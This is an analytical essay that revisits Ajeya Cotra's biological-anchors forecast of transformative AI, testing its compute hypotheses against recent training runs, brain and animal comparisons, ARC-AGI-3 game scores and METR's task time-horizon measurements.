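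The 2020 argument set a lower bar than full transformation, though. Cotra expected that if small runs were enough, some company would at least have trained models with a massive economic impact, which should be visible before growth reaches 20%. Companies also try much harder now. The largest run of 2019 had cost only about $1 million, so in 2020 she had to reason from what companies could have spent. By 2025 xAI had spent several hundred million dollars on one run. The lower bar and the greater effort both raise s.

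A larger doubt is whether anyone has trained the right kind of model. A hypothesis about the minimum compute can be true even if every run so far has used that compute badly. Cotra describes two ways the lifetime hypothesis might be right, and the test bears on each very differently.

The first route is a small model that would need only 1e11 or 1e12 FLOP per subjective second, at least 10,000 times less than her central estimate, and would learn from data points lasting 1 to 10 seconds. Her formula implies that training it would take about 1e23 to 7e25 FLOP. GPT-4's adjusted compute was already above that range in 2023, and GPT-4 was trained to predict the next word, which is about as short a horizon as there is. Dozens of companies have since trained models on a similar scale, so if this route worked, somebody would probably have found it.

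The second route is a brain-sized model, with around 1e15 parameters, that learns some transformative task about as efficiently as a human baby could. Cotra knew of no plausible path to such a model within a few years, and nobody has built one. Market pressure can make companies buy more chips, but it can't guarantee that they discover a particular algorithm. For this route s is close to zero, and the 2025 training runs leave the route about as likely as it was in 2020. Halving s to allow for untried methods would lower the average from 0.7 to 0.35, close to the last column of the table.

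Even perfect evidence barely changes the weight of hypotheses with a low F. At 3x a year, Grok 4 has passed 2 to 9% of the medium-horizon band. Even at 9%, with s set to 1, the medium-horizon weight ends up slightly above 30%, because the lifetime and short-horizon hypotheses lose more. Under the long-horizon and evolution hypotheses, the absence of transformative AI in 2026 was almost certain.

Because the lifetime band is wide, developers would have to pass 90% of its probability, or roughly 2.5e34 FLOP, to cut that hypothesis's weight to about a tenth. If chips and algorithms each contributed 3x a year, developers would reach that point in early 2031, when they would also be at the medium-horizon median.

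### Was the lifetime weight too low to begin with?

Even before the runs of 2025, some forecasters thought Cotra had given the lifetime hypothesis too little weight. In 2022 Hobbhahn called her update against affordable levels of compute "too radical". He thought it not completely implausible that a model like GPT-5 or a third version of Gato could be transformative. Gato was a Google DeepMind system that could play games, hold a conversation and control a robot arm. Hobbhahn also thought human childhood was an inefficient way to train, because a person sees little data, can't learn in parallel and has to run on limited energy. A machine might therefore need less computation than a brain, whereas Cotra had assumed it would need more.

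His best guess gave the lifetime hypothesis 10%, and his more aggressive version gave it 16%. The best guess is closer to Cotra's 5% than it seems, because undoing the 2020 discount would raise her figure to about 7%, or to about 9% if the discount actually halved the weight. Most of her scepticism had other grounds, mainly the evidence that models need many more examples than people do.

By 2022 language models could often learn a task from a few examples in their instructions, which made the old argument that machines need many more examples than humans look less decisive. One reply is that bees can also learn from a few examples, and nobody takes this as a sign that they are close to human intelligence. Another is that if modest amounts of computation were enough for general, long-range planning, it would be surprising that bees and mice did not evolve it.

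A cruder argument for a higher weight ignores the details of the six hypotheses. Evolution's 1e41 FLOP is a loose upper limit, so this argument spreads 85% of the probability evenly over the 17 OOM between 1e24 and 1e41. Each OOM gets 5%, and the first five, which include the lifetime hypothesis, get 25%. With compute adjusted at 3x a year, Grok 4 has covered those five OOM, so with s at 1 this view loses the whole 25%, more than a view that started with a lower weight. The remaining 12 OOM then get about 6.7% each. Adjusted compute has been growing by about one OOM a year, so this view still leaves a nearly 7% chance of transformative AI for each further year of growth.

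Hobbhahn's best guess is that a transformative model would run on about 30 times less compute than Cotra's best guess implies. Smaller models also need less data, so under Cotra's formula the short-horizon median falls from 1e31 to about 2e28 FLOP, which Grok 4 has already passed. With s at 1, Hobbhahn's lifetime weight drops from 10% to between 5 and 6%, and his short-horizon weight from 24% to about 13%. Before rescaling, the test removes 27 percentage points in total from his weights, compared with 8 from Cotra's.

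In December 2023 Hobbhahn went further and put substantial probability on AI that could automate most current jobs before 2026. No such system had appeared by then. GPT-5, released in August 2025, was not transformative either, but it is an imperfect test of his earlier suggestion because OpenAI trained it with less compute than GPT-4.5, and anyone writing about GPT-5 in 2022 probably expected a much larger model.

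## Do current models resemble the ones the hypotheses describe?

Cotra calculates the totals for the horizon hypotheses by multiplying a model's compute per subjective second, its horizon and its amount of data, so a training run can reach the same total with very different values for the three. DeepSeek-V3, one of the few large recent models whose inputs are public, uses about 1/30,000 as much compute per subjective second as Cotra's central model. It has about 1/450 as many parameters but trained on about ten times as much data per parameter.

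### Running cost and size

To run a model on one token takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter. DeepSeek-V3 activates 37 billion parameters per token, and a person reads at roughly four tokens a second, so

2 × 3.7e10 × 4 = 3e11 FLOP per subjective second

The table shows the same calculation for two models that use all their parameters on every token. The last row uses Cotra's data formula, K × P^α, with her values of K = 1,700 and α = 0.8.

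| | Cotra's central model | GPT-3 | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP per subjective second | 1e16 | 1.4e12 | 3.2e12 | 3e11 |
| Parameters | 3e14 | 1.75e11 | 4.05e11 | 6.7e11 (3.7e10 active) |
| FLOP per parameter per subjective second | 30 | 8 | 8 | 0.4 |
| Data points used in training | 6.5e14 | 3e11 | 1.6e13 | 1.5e13 |
| Data points per parameter | 2 | 1.7 | 39 | 22 |
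| Data points the formula predicts | 6.5e14 | 1.7e12 | 3.3e12 | 4.9e12 |

Cotra expected researchers to raise the values in the third row, because a model with fewer parameters needs less data. Developers of mixture-of-experts models have lowered them instead, which makes DeepSeek-V3 more like a brain in one respect than GPT-3 was. DeepSeek-V3 uses about 5.5% of its parameters on each token, so at reading speed it uses an average parameter about 0.2 times per second. By the estimate Cotra uses, a synapse in the human brain fires 0.1 to 2 times per second.

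OpenAI has not published the size of its 2026 models, but training compute gives a rough upper limit. If a frontier run used 1e26 FLOP, Epoch AI's figure for mid-2026, and spent all of it on pre-training with 15 trillion tokens, about as many as Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-V3 used, the model would have about 1.1e12 active parameters and use 9e12 FLOP per subjective second. The same assumptions give 4e13 for Grok 4, which used 5e26 FLOP. The real figures are probably lower, because more tokens or more reinforcement learning would mean a smaller model. Even the upper limit for Grok 4 is over 200 times lower than Cotra's 1e16 and about 25 times lower than her estimate for the human brain.

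### Bees, mice and language models

Cotra also compared models with animals. A mouse has about 1e12 synapses, which she converted to about 1e12 FLOP/s. Her framework implied that 2020 models should be substantially less capable than mice and only somewhat more capable than bees, and she thought this was not obviously inconsistent with what people saw. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, a 2021 summary of her draft for general readers, Karnofsky put GPT-3 slightly below a mouse brain and the large models before 2020 near a honeybee's. He thought GPT-3 wrote like a person who puts no more than a second of thought into each word.

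Running DeepSeek-V3 takes more compute than a bee's brain and less than a mouse's. Llama 3.1 405B takes about three times as much as a mouse's brain. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, which activates about 3 billion parameters, takes about 2.4e10 FLOP per subjective second, roughly twice the estimate for a honeybee given below. All three models can write working code, which no mouse can do. Among the models, too, more compute does not always mean more ability, since DeepSeek-V3 is far more capable than GPT-3 but uses a fifth of the compute per token.

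Either Cotra's brain-based figure is too high or the comparison with animals does not hold. Shor, then an intern at Open Philanthropy, tried to find out which by comparing published results for bees and a computer-vision model on nearly the same task, classifying images after seeing one example of each category.

The bee data came from a 2004 experiment. Bees flew into a maze, saw a sample picture, and then chose among four pictures on a far wall, one of which led to sugar water. In training, the correct picture was an exact match for the sample. In the test, it was a different picture of the same kind (a star-shaped flower, a round flower, a plant stem or a landscape), and the bees chose correctly about 60% of the time, against 25% for guessing. Shor estimates that this corresponds to about 55% with five choices. The comparison model, published in 2019, scored 73% on a five-choice test with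 small photographs.

The vision model needed about 2e7 FLOP to classify an image. Shor estimated the bee's whole brain at 1.3e10 FLOP/s, assumed that about a third of it works on the task, and allowed five seconds for the decision. That gives 2e10 FLOP for the bee, about 1,000 times as much as the model.

The comparison is biased against the bees in several ways. The vision model could do nothing else, whereas a bee also navigates, flies and forages. The researchers had trained the bees only to match identical pictures, and had placed the pictures so far away that each probably covered about 20 by 20 pixels of a bee's vision. The five-second figure is a guess. Bees also needed far fewer examples than the model to learn this kind of task. Rohin Shah, who raised some of these objections, made a "wild guess" that a transformative model might need 20 times less compute than the human brain. Shor's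 result, taken literally, would give 1,000 times less, and Cotra had assumed ten times more.

These guesses change the training requirement a great deal. The next table puts the three running costs through Cotra's formula, keeping her ratio of about 30 FLOP per parameter:

| Running cost of a transformative model | Short horizon | Medium horizon | Long horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1e16 (Cotra) | 2e32 FLOP | 2e35 FLOP | 2e38 FLOP |
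| 5e13 (Shah's guess) | 1.6e28 FLOP | 1.6e31 FLOP | 1.6e34 FLOP |
| 1e12 (Shor, taken literally) | 1.4e25 FLOP | 1.4e28 FLOP | 1.4e31 FLOP |

In the bottom row, GPT-4 had passed the short-horizon figure by March 2023 without any adjustment for algorithms, and Grok 4's adjusted 1.2e29 FLOP also exceeds the medium-horizon figure. Anyone who concludes that the brain figure is thousands of times too high has to explain why transformative AI has not followed. The natural explanation within the formula is a long horizon. A much lower brain figure combined with a short horizon fits the record worst.

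The problem may instead be the comparison between models and brains. Shor points out that a person uses a few quadrillion times more compute than a desktop computer to add two numbers, and nobody concludes from this that a desktop computer could replace a person. How much compute a brain needs relative to a machine depends on the task, and machines have the greatest advantage on tasks that evolution never selected for. Reading and writing are recent inventions, so text may be closer to arithmetic than to vision. Language models also learn from text that people wrote, so they get the products of human thought without having to work them out. A mouse has no such help, and it has to see, balance and escape predators in real time. A model that controlled a mouse's body as well as a mouse does, using 1e12 FLOP/s, would be much better evidence that Cotra's figure is too high.

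A model can also make up for its smaller size by running longer. When a reasoning model works on a hard problem, a fair comparison counts the compute for the whole solution rather than the compute per second. At Cotra's 1e15 FLOP/s, an hour of human thought takes 3.6e18 FLOP. The same compute would let DeepSeek-V3 write about 50 million tokens, or five months of continuous subjective time. A system that explores for that long could match an hour of expert work without ever matching the expert's brain in compute per second.

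For economic purposes, though, it doesn't matter much how a model does the work. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) credits its GPT-5.6 Sol model with solving the cycle double cover conjecture, an old open problem in mathematics. If that model's training compute was near Epoch AI's figure of 1e26 FLOP, the model probably ran on less than 1% of a brain's compute per subjective second. Results like this make ten brains look too high for work that people do in text. They are much weaker evidence about physical work, or about learning a job over several months.

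### How much data a model needs

The table of components contains a case of a total that comes out right for the wrong reasons. For GPT-3, Cotra's formula predicts 1.7e12 tokens, and multiplying by the 3.5e11 FLOP it takes to run the model on one token gives 5.9e23 FLOP. The actual figure was about 3e23, within a factor of two. But GPT-3 trained on nearly six times less data than the formula predicts, and the formula as written counts only the cost of running the model, when training costs about three times as much per token. The two errors partly cancel. (Cotra may have meant K to absorb the factor of three.)

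In 2022 researchers at DeepMind corrected the 2020 scaling results behind Cotra's data formula. They found that as compute budgets grow, developers should increase parameters and training tokens in equal proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter. Their 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, outperformed a model four times its size trained with about the same compute.

In Cotra's notation, the Chinchilla rule has K = 20 and α = 1. It agrees with her formula at about 4 billion parameters, and the two diverge above that. At 3e14 parameters, her formula gives 6.5e14 data points and Chinchilla gives 6e15, about nine times as many. If a transformative model has to be that large, the 2022 Chinchilla result raises all three horizon estimates by about one order of magnitude, taking the short-horizon estimate from 2e32 to about 2e33 FLOP.

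But the rule describes how to use compute efficiently, and the same experiments showed that a smaller model trained on more data can match a larger one with less compute. Which effect matters more depends on whether the brain fixes the size of the model. An animal can't read faster or live through several childhoods to get more experience, so evolution may have increased ability through a larger brain where a developer would use more data. In that case, a developer would choose fewer than 3e14 parameters, and Chinchilla lowers the compute requirement. This reading seems better because it matches what developers have done since. Llama 3.1 405B trained on 39 tokens per parameter and DeepSeek-V3 on 22, or 400 per active parameter. A smaller model is also cheaper to run.

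The rule also applies only to predicting the next token. Hilton and colleagues found that for models that learn by acting, the multiplier differs enormously between tasks. In the discussion of Epoch AI's work on horizon lengths, one reader interpreted the evidence as allowing an exponent from about 0.3 to 1.6. Nobody has measured the exponent for a task that resembles transformative work.

The gap in training data is even larger than the gap in model size. A short-horizon data point lasts 32 subjective seconds at the median, or about 130 tokens, so Cotra's 6.5e14 data points would come to 8e16 tokens. DeepSeek-V3 trained on 5,600 times fewer. Each token it predicted in pre-training was a separate data point lasting a quarter of a subjective second, below the one-second minimum of the short-horizon range. Pre-training on 8e16 tokens would require thousands of times more data than any of these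 models has used, and much of it would presumably have to come from models acting in simulated environments.

The earlier calculation puts Grok 4 at 1.2e29 FLOP of 2020-equivalent compute, within two orders of magnitude of the short-horizon median, but that figure includes a multiplier of 243 for better algorithms. Grok 4 is a much smaller model than the one Cotra describes and was trained on much less data. Applying the multiplier is legitimate if the hypothesis concerns the compute needed to reach a given ability, but the result is weaker support if the hypothesis depends on a model of roughly the brain's size.

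### Learning a new video game

Cotra's example of a model that learns an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person is her one worked prediction for an ability short of transformative AI, which makes it possible to check the formula without waiting for the economy. With one subjective hour per data point, it works out as follows:

3,600 × 1e11 × 1,700 × (3e9)^0.8 = 2.3e25 FLOP

With her inputs, the model would play for about 7 million years, compared with the 400,000 years AlphaStar spent on a single game. The run would have cost $200 million in 2020. It would now cost about $20 million at the price per FLOP implied by Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4.

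The closest existing test is ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games released by the non-profit ARC Prize in March 2026. Players get no instructions and must work out the controls, rules and goal by trial and error. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* says the games isolate abstract reasoning, and they assume only basic knowledge that everyone shares. ARC Prize tested them on about 500 members of the public, and people can solve every game. The score depends on both whether the player finishes and how many actions it takes, so a model that solves a game with many unnecessary actions scores badly.

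When the benchmark came out, no model reached 1%. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%. These figures all come from ARC Prize's standard harness, the software that shows the game to the model and passes back its moves. The harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. In October, Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* still called Astra's scores record-breaking.

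Scores on ARC-AGI-3 depend almost as much on the harness as on the model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 99.9% on a second harness, which keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories. With this harness and its highest reasoning setting, Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. OpenAI had already used the same two features to triple GPT-5.6 Sol's score to 38.3%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. On the public games, which developers can study beforehand, May 2026 entries in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* ranged from 5.2% for an entry from ARC Prize to 63.1% for one from an outside developer, depending on the scaffolding.

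Critics quoted by Live Science attribute the 99.9% to OpenAI's own software, and ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare companies. But OpenAI's harness is arguably fairer for testing Cotra's prediction, because a person learning a game remembers what they were thinking a minute ago, while a model in the standard harness has to rebuild its thoughts from notes.

Astra's method also resembles the meta-learning Cotra had in mind. ARC Prize found that Astra turned each game into a compact set of rules in its own notation, with the positions of objects, the effect of each control and a list of planned moves. In 2020 Cotra knew of no model that could do something a person would need several minutes to learn, but Astra can now do so in this class of games.

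The match with her prediction is still loose. She assumed an hour of play, and noted that learning a game well takes people several hours. ARC Prize's human players got through about nine games in a 90-minute session, or ten minutes each. Using ten minutes in the formula would lower the compute estimate to about 4e24 FLOP. The games also have fixed rules and clear goals, and they wait for the player to move, so they lack the uncertainty of most video games and don't require reflexes. Finally, the formula uses subjective time, while counting actions leaves out how long a model thinks between moves. Astra may have taken far longer than a person in subjective time.

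The bigger problem is that nobody trained the model Cotra described. Her estimate is for a small network trained only to learn new games, whereas Astra is a general model of unknown size. If Astra used about 1e26 FLOP and algorithmic efficiency improved 3x a year, its 2020-equivalent compute is close to 1e29 FLOP, or about 4,000 times her estimate. Its success would be consistent with her estimate and with estimates thousands of times higher.

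The earlier failures are hard to interpret for the same reason. GPT-4 matched Cotra's 2e25 FLOP in 2023 before any adjustment, and three years later much larger models still scored under 1%. Cotra claimed only that a training run aimed at learning games like a person would succeed with that much compute, so these scores don't count heavily against her estimate. The jump from under 1% to 62.7% in six months was also too fast for growth in compute to explain, since even 5x a year is only about 2.2x in half a year. Changes in training methods and data must account for most of it. Training a model of about 3 billion parameters only on unfamiliar games would be a real test of Cotra's claim, and the $20 million cost is well within what AI companies spend.

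### What the games say about the genome hypothesis

The same example was Cotra's main evidence against the genome hypothesis, which would have made the game-learner cheap when nobody who tried had managed to build one. A mouse's genome is essentially the same size as a person's, so the game-learning model would need 7.5e8 parameters. Cotra assumed one data point for each:

1e11 × 3,600 × 7.5e8 = 2.7e23 FLOP

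That is slightly less than GPT-3's training compute, and Cotra put the cost at $2.25 million.

The low cost depends on assuming one data point per parameter, but her own formula gives about 28 for a model this small. That raises the cost to 7.7e24 FLOP, or around $77 million at her 2020 prices, which is only a third of the estimate for an ordinary network. Nobody would have spent $77 million on learning video games in 2020, so if her formula holds at that scale, the failures she pointed to provide little evidence about the hypothesis.

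ARC-AGI-3 adds a little evidence for her view. It gave developers a public reason to build a game-learner that needs little compute, and at ten minutes per game the genome version would take between 4e22 and 1.3e24 FLOP, which many companies can afford. The high scores have instead come from large general models and from scaffolding built around them. However, six months is a short time to find a new kind of architecture.

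Current models are stronger evidence against the literal version, in which a network as compact as a genome would perform over ten million FLOP per parameter every subjective second. They perform between 0.4 and 8, and mixture-of-experts designs have widened the gap since 2020. Cotra based her 10% weight mainly on the looser version, which mixes many short data points with fewer long ones. Developers now train in roughly that pattern, with a great deal of text prediction followed by reinforcement learning on longer problems. However, the hypothesis requires about 2e10 long data points, each lasting at least a subjective year. No published training run has included anything of that length, so the looser version remains untested.

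## Do long tasks done by current models favor the short-horizon hypothesis?

Current models get nearly all their training feedback within a fraction of a subjective second, yet they complete software tasks that take a skilled person a working day or more. This favors Cotra's short-horizon hypothesis for work with clear goals that a program can check. It is much weaker evidence for the hypothesis on skills that take people months to learn, which were her main reason for thinking that transformative AI might need a long horizon.

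### Training horizons and task horizons

Cotra's effective horizon length, the H in her formula, is how much experience it takes during training to tell whether a small change to the model helped. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a different quantity called the time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a finished model completes with a 50% success rate. A model could get feedback after every word in training and later finish a task that takes a person all day.

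The units also differ. H counts the model's subjective time, whereas METR measures a task's difficulty by the time it takes humans. The AI agents it tests are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. In *Beyond The Last Horizon*, the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, credits Cotra with the earliest discussion of horizons it knows of, but says its own use of the term comes more directly from work by the researcher Richard Ngo.

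Cotra's definition of H also covers more than the delay before feedback. Several other things can lengthen H, including inputs that are rare but very important. A language model gets feedback on every token, but if only one token in a thousand depends on a plan laid out pages earlier, the model reads for about four subjective minutes between tests of its planning. Measuring H by the length of text a model can take in at once gives a similar answer. GPT-3 could handle 2,048 tokens, or eight and a half minutes of reading, and its training data filled about 150 million such windows. Next-token prediction therefore has an H between a quarter of a second and several minutes, depending on the skill. That whole span is within the short-horizon range, which runs to 17 minutes.

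### METR's measurements

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) introduced the time horizon, the task length at which a model has a 50% chance of success. The tasks are self-contained problems in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can score. For most tasks, METR paid professionals with an average of about five years' experience to work as fast as they could, and used the average time of those who succeeded as the task's length. A model attempts each task six times, and METR estimates its time horizon by fitting a curve that relates its chance of success to task length.

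| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | Released March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | Released February 2025 | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | Released August 2025 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | Released February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | Evaluated March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

These figures are inexact. The first three come from a table that METR published in January 2026, before it fixed a mistake in its curve-fitting. In March, METR (2026) explained that the fix lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, which could bring GPT-5's down to about 170 minutes. The choice of tasks matters even more, as GPT-5's horizon was 137 minutes on METR's earlier, smaller set of tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which draws on METR's data file, gives Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon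 of 4.9 hours, with a 95% interval of 2.7 to 10.4 hours.

The largest value is only a lower bound, because METR has too few long tasks to measure horizons beyond 16 hours reliably, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A 50% success rate is also a low bar for anyone who wants to hand over work without checking it. At 80%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon falls from an hour to about 15 minutes. The 50% is also an average, and a model's success rate can vary widely between tasks of similar length. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

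Doubling the length of a task doesn't always make it harder by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 models from 228 tasks without assuming a straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time. It found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, then climbs steadily. Much of the increase in time horizon from GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet therefore involved little increase in difficulty, and the later increase from one hour to twelve was harder to achieve.

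In November 2026 METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present the results as a sign that capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models are weaker on tasks that call for judgment.

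### Hours of work from a fraction of a second of feedback

In 2020, GPT-3 seemed able to do only tasks that take a person less than a minute, which Cotra found consistent with a short effective horizon. Its successors now do tasks several hundred times longer, although next-token prediction still supplies nearly all their data points. If quick feedback limited models to quick tasks, they should have stayed near GPT-3's level.

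Two of the shortcuts Cotra had listed could explain this. A model might learn short reasoning steps one at a time and then chain thousands of them. Someone who sells a company, for example, can explain the decision in such steps: the offer is good because the company isn't worth much, and it isn't worth much because its user base is too small. Skills learned on short tasks might also generalize to longer ones on their own. A large model that practised arithmetic on numbers of increasing length would probably learn the rules, which work for numbers of any length.

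METR's tasks are a reasonable test of chaining short skills, because METR excludes work that splits into independent pieces. A thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A typical long task resembles debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only if you remember the earlier ones. Models that do this for hours are combining short skills in a way that Cotra thought possible but could not confirm. She had expected researchers to need years of work on infrastructure and know-how, and thought they were more likely to get horizons down to a few subjective minutes in 2030 or 2040 than in 2020.

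Software may be an unusually favorable case, though. Cotra later pointed out that most of the reasoning behind a piece of code is visible in the code, whereas a biology paper leaves out much of the thinking and experimenting that produced it. A model that predicts code token by token is learning from the finished product of long work. The same training should help less in fields where people don't write their work down. METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

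### How much reinforcement learning lengthens the training horizon

GPT-4 learned almost entirely by predicting tokens, and its time horizon was a few minutes. Models reached horizons of hours after developers began using much more reinforcement learning. METR's researchers suggested in 2025 that rewarding models for the outcomes of long sequences of actions might explain why horizons had grown faster since 2024. If so, current models could be able to do long tasks because they were trained on feedback over longer sequences, which would make those tasks poor evidence for the short-horizon hypothesis.

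Cotra's own method for mixing horizons helps to judge this. She imagined a learner that must work out how to move a complicated body, a skill with feedback at every step, and also that moving left for 10,000 steps earns a reward. Its effective horizon is the average over all its data points:

H = (N × 1 + M × 10,000) / (N + M)

N is the number of one-step data points and M the number of 10,000-step ones. In other words, H is total experience divided by the number of data points. For a language model, each quarter-second token in pre-training is one data point, and so is each reinforcement learning episode, however long it runs. The table assumes episodes of one subjective hour and treats compute as proportional to subjective time:

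| Share of training compute spent on hour-long episodes | Average H | Position in Cotra's ranges |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.25 seconds | Below the short-horizon range |
| 50% | 0.5 seconds | Below the short-horizon range |
| 90% | 2.5 seconds | Short |
| 99% | 25 seconds | Short, near the median |
| 99.99% | 25 minutes | Medium |

Developers of the leading models rarely publish these shares or the length of their episodes. The best clue is xAI's hint that the split was roughly even for Grok 4, which would put its average H at half a second. The AI Futures Project guesses that training is about 90% next-token prediction, 9% simple coding problems and short essays, and 1% everything else. If those are shares of compute, the average is even lower. Even if reinforcement learning grew to 99% of a run, H would remain near the middle of the short-horizon range.

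However, an average can hide what the long episodes contribute. If models learn something from hour-long practice that they cannot learn from text, it makes sense to treat that practice as a separate stage with an H of one hour, in the medium-horizon range. But that stage has taken little compute. If Grok 4 pre-trained on about 15 trillion tokens, an equal amount of reinforcement learning would cover about 120,000 subjective years, enough for a billion hour-long episodes. Cotra's formula requires 6.5e14 data points at brain scale, or 650,000 times as many.

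The low compute use matters because the hypotheses are about how much compute training needs. Cotra described a view in which a fixed share of data points, perhaps 1%, must be long for a model to learn the crucial long-range skills. With hour-long episodes, a 1% share would make reinforcement learning take about 144 times as much compute as pre-training. xAI used about the same amount of compute for each. For the tasks METR measures, a comparatively small number of long episodes seems to have been enough, which fits Cotra's suggestion that the long-range part of a skill may be simple.

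Giving models more practice on long tasks is also closer to feasible than it may seem. The AI Futures Project argues that nobody can have a model beat a billion video games, partly because at ten hours each this would take ten billion hours. By the estimate above, ten billion hours is only about ten times the experience in Grok 4's reinforcement learning. The project's other reason, that a billion games don't exist, looks like the tighter limit.

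### Does METR's data rule out the "seconds" anchor?

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander draws the opposite conclusion from the same measurements. In his description, the three horizon hypotheses differ in whether an AI would need to plan over seconds, weeks or years. He considers the "seconds" anchor ruled out because, he writes, models can already do most tasks that take people seconds and are close to doing tasks that take a day.

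Under Cotra's definition, the short-horizon hypothesis is that a brain-sized model could become transformative through training on short data points. The hypothesis concerns the length of the training feedback, not the length of the tasks the model can do, and such a model might well handle tasks that last for weeks. A time horizon longer than a few seconds is therefore no evidence against the hypothesis. The absence of transformative AI after so much short-horizon training does count against it, but at Grok 4's scale that absence takes only a few percentage points off the hypothesis's weight.

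Alexander also doubts that AI will need a horizon of years. Few human projects take that long without being divisible into shorter ones, and he suspects that the average employee at an AI company stays for less than a year, which would mean that a succession of people with short horizons can do valuable work. That is a fair point about tasks, but Cotra's case for long horizons is about learning. On her account, evolution took hundreds of millions of generations to select for the ability to learn that even a short-term employee brings to the job.

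He then cites an AI Futures Project guess that models will need a time horizon between a few weeks and a few months for serious self-improvement, and concludes that all three anchors were off by at least a factor of ten. That conclusion seems too strong even on his reading, because Cotra's long-horizon range begins at 1.7 weeks.

### Slow feedback and real work

A better argument for longer horizons is that models do worst where feedback is slow. In METR's November 2026 tests, models designed new evaluations for AI systems, but METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning is hard to apply when success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm, as it does when a researcher picks a new direction. Under Cotra's framework, we would expect this pattern if the missing skills have a large H. Vague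 goals or a lack of examples could also produce it, and METR's tests do not distinguish between these explanations.

METR's older tasks leave out learning on the job almost entirely. They come with full instructions so that a newcomer can do them, and METR compares a two-hour task to work that a new hire or freelancer could finish in two hours. METR chose one month, or 167 working hours, as a possible threshold for transformative AI, partly because that is roughly when new employees finish settling in and start to add value. A model with a 16-hour horizon is still about a factor of ten short of that threshold.

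Company data gives some idea of the gap. OpenAI estimated how often its agents completed real research tasks without help, and published the results in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026):

| Human work required | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Fitting a curve like METR's to the two points for each month gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. These horizons are several times shorter than METR's figures for the best models of the spring, but they grew fast, doubling about every five months. The 80% horizon barely grew, from about 13 minutes in March to 16 in October. These estimates are uncertain because each curve is fitted to only two points, and the 80% values lie well outside the range OpenAI reported.

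The slow growth at 80% agrees with Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which finds that horizons on OpenAI's own work grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart would suggest. Naam attributes the gap to the fact that benchmarks need tasks a program can mark right or wrong, which filters out the messiness of real jobs. METR has similarly found that its agents do worse on messier tasks and when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic test.

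The real-work data weakens the case for short horizons but doesn't reverse it. Even by the lower figures, models complete hours of research work after training on data points that mostly lasted a fraction of a second. But most of this work happens in files the model can read. A job that depends on months of unwritten experience would better test the long-horizon hypothesis, and neither OpenAI nor METR has measured one.

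### Cotra's move toward short horizons

Cotra reconsidered the question in a 2022 update that brought her median date for transformative AI forward to around 2040 and raised her probability of its arrival by 2036 from 15% to 35%. She had previously pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker does, scientific research in particular. The most important reason for the update was that she now thought automating most of machine learning research and engineering would be enough, because the resulting systems could then automate the rest. If people needed ten years to build an AI scientist, AI systems that made the field ten times faster would cut that to one year.

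Cotra's lower bar for transformative AI also shortened the training horizon she thought it would require. She hadn't seen evidence of a large drop in the compute needed to train models that learn new skills as efficiently as humans, but she decided that the first transformative models might not need that ability. Coding models could speed up AI research while staying close to what they saw in training, and efficient learning could come later.

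Cotra also began to put significant weight on the possibility that training would take about as much compute as scaling a language model up to roughly the size of a brain. This lowers H from the short-horizon median of 32 seconds to about 1 second, and the requirement from 1e31 to about 3e29 FLOP. If algorithmic progress is 3x a year, Grok 4 is within a factor of three of that requirement, and at 6x a year it is well past it. Her version allows reinforcement learning as long as it needs many orders of magnitude less data than pre-training. A billion episodes, compared with 15 trillion tokens of pre-training, would meet that condition.

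Her other reasons changed her forecast date more than her estimate of the horizon. Her estimate of how much compute a dollar bought in 2020 had been nearly ten times too low. She also gave more weight to the chance that useful AI would attract investment and speed up its own development. Finally, progress in deep learning had not stalled.

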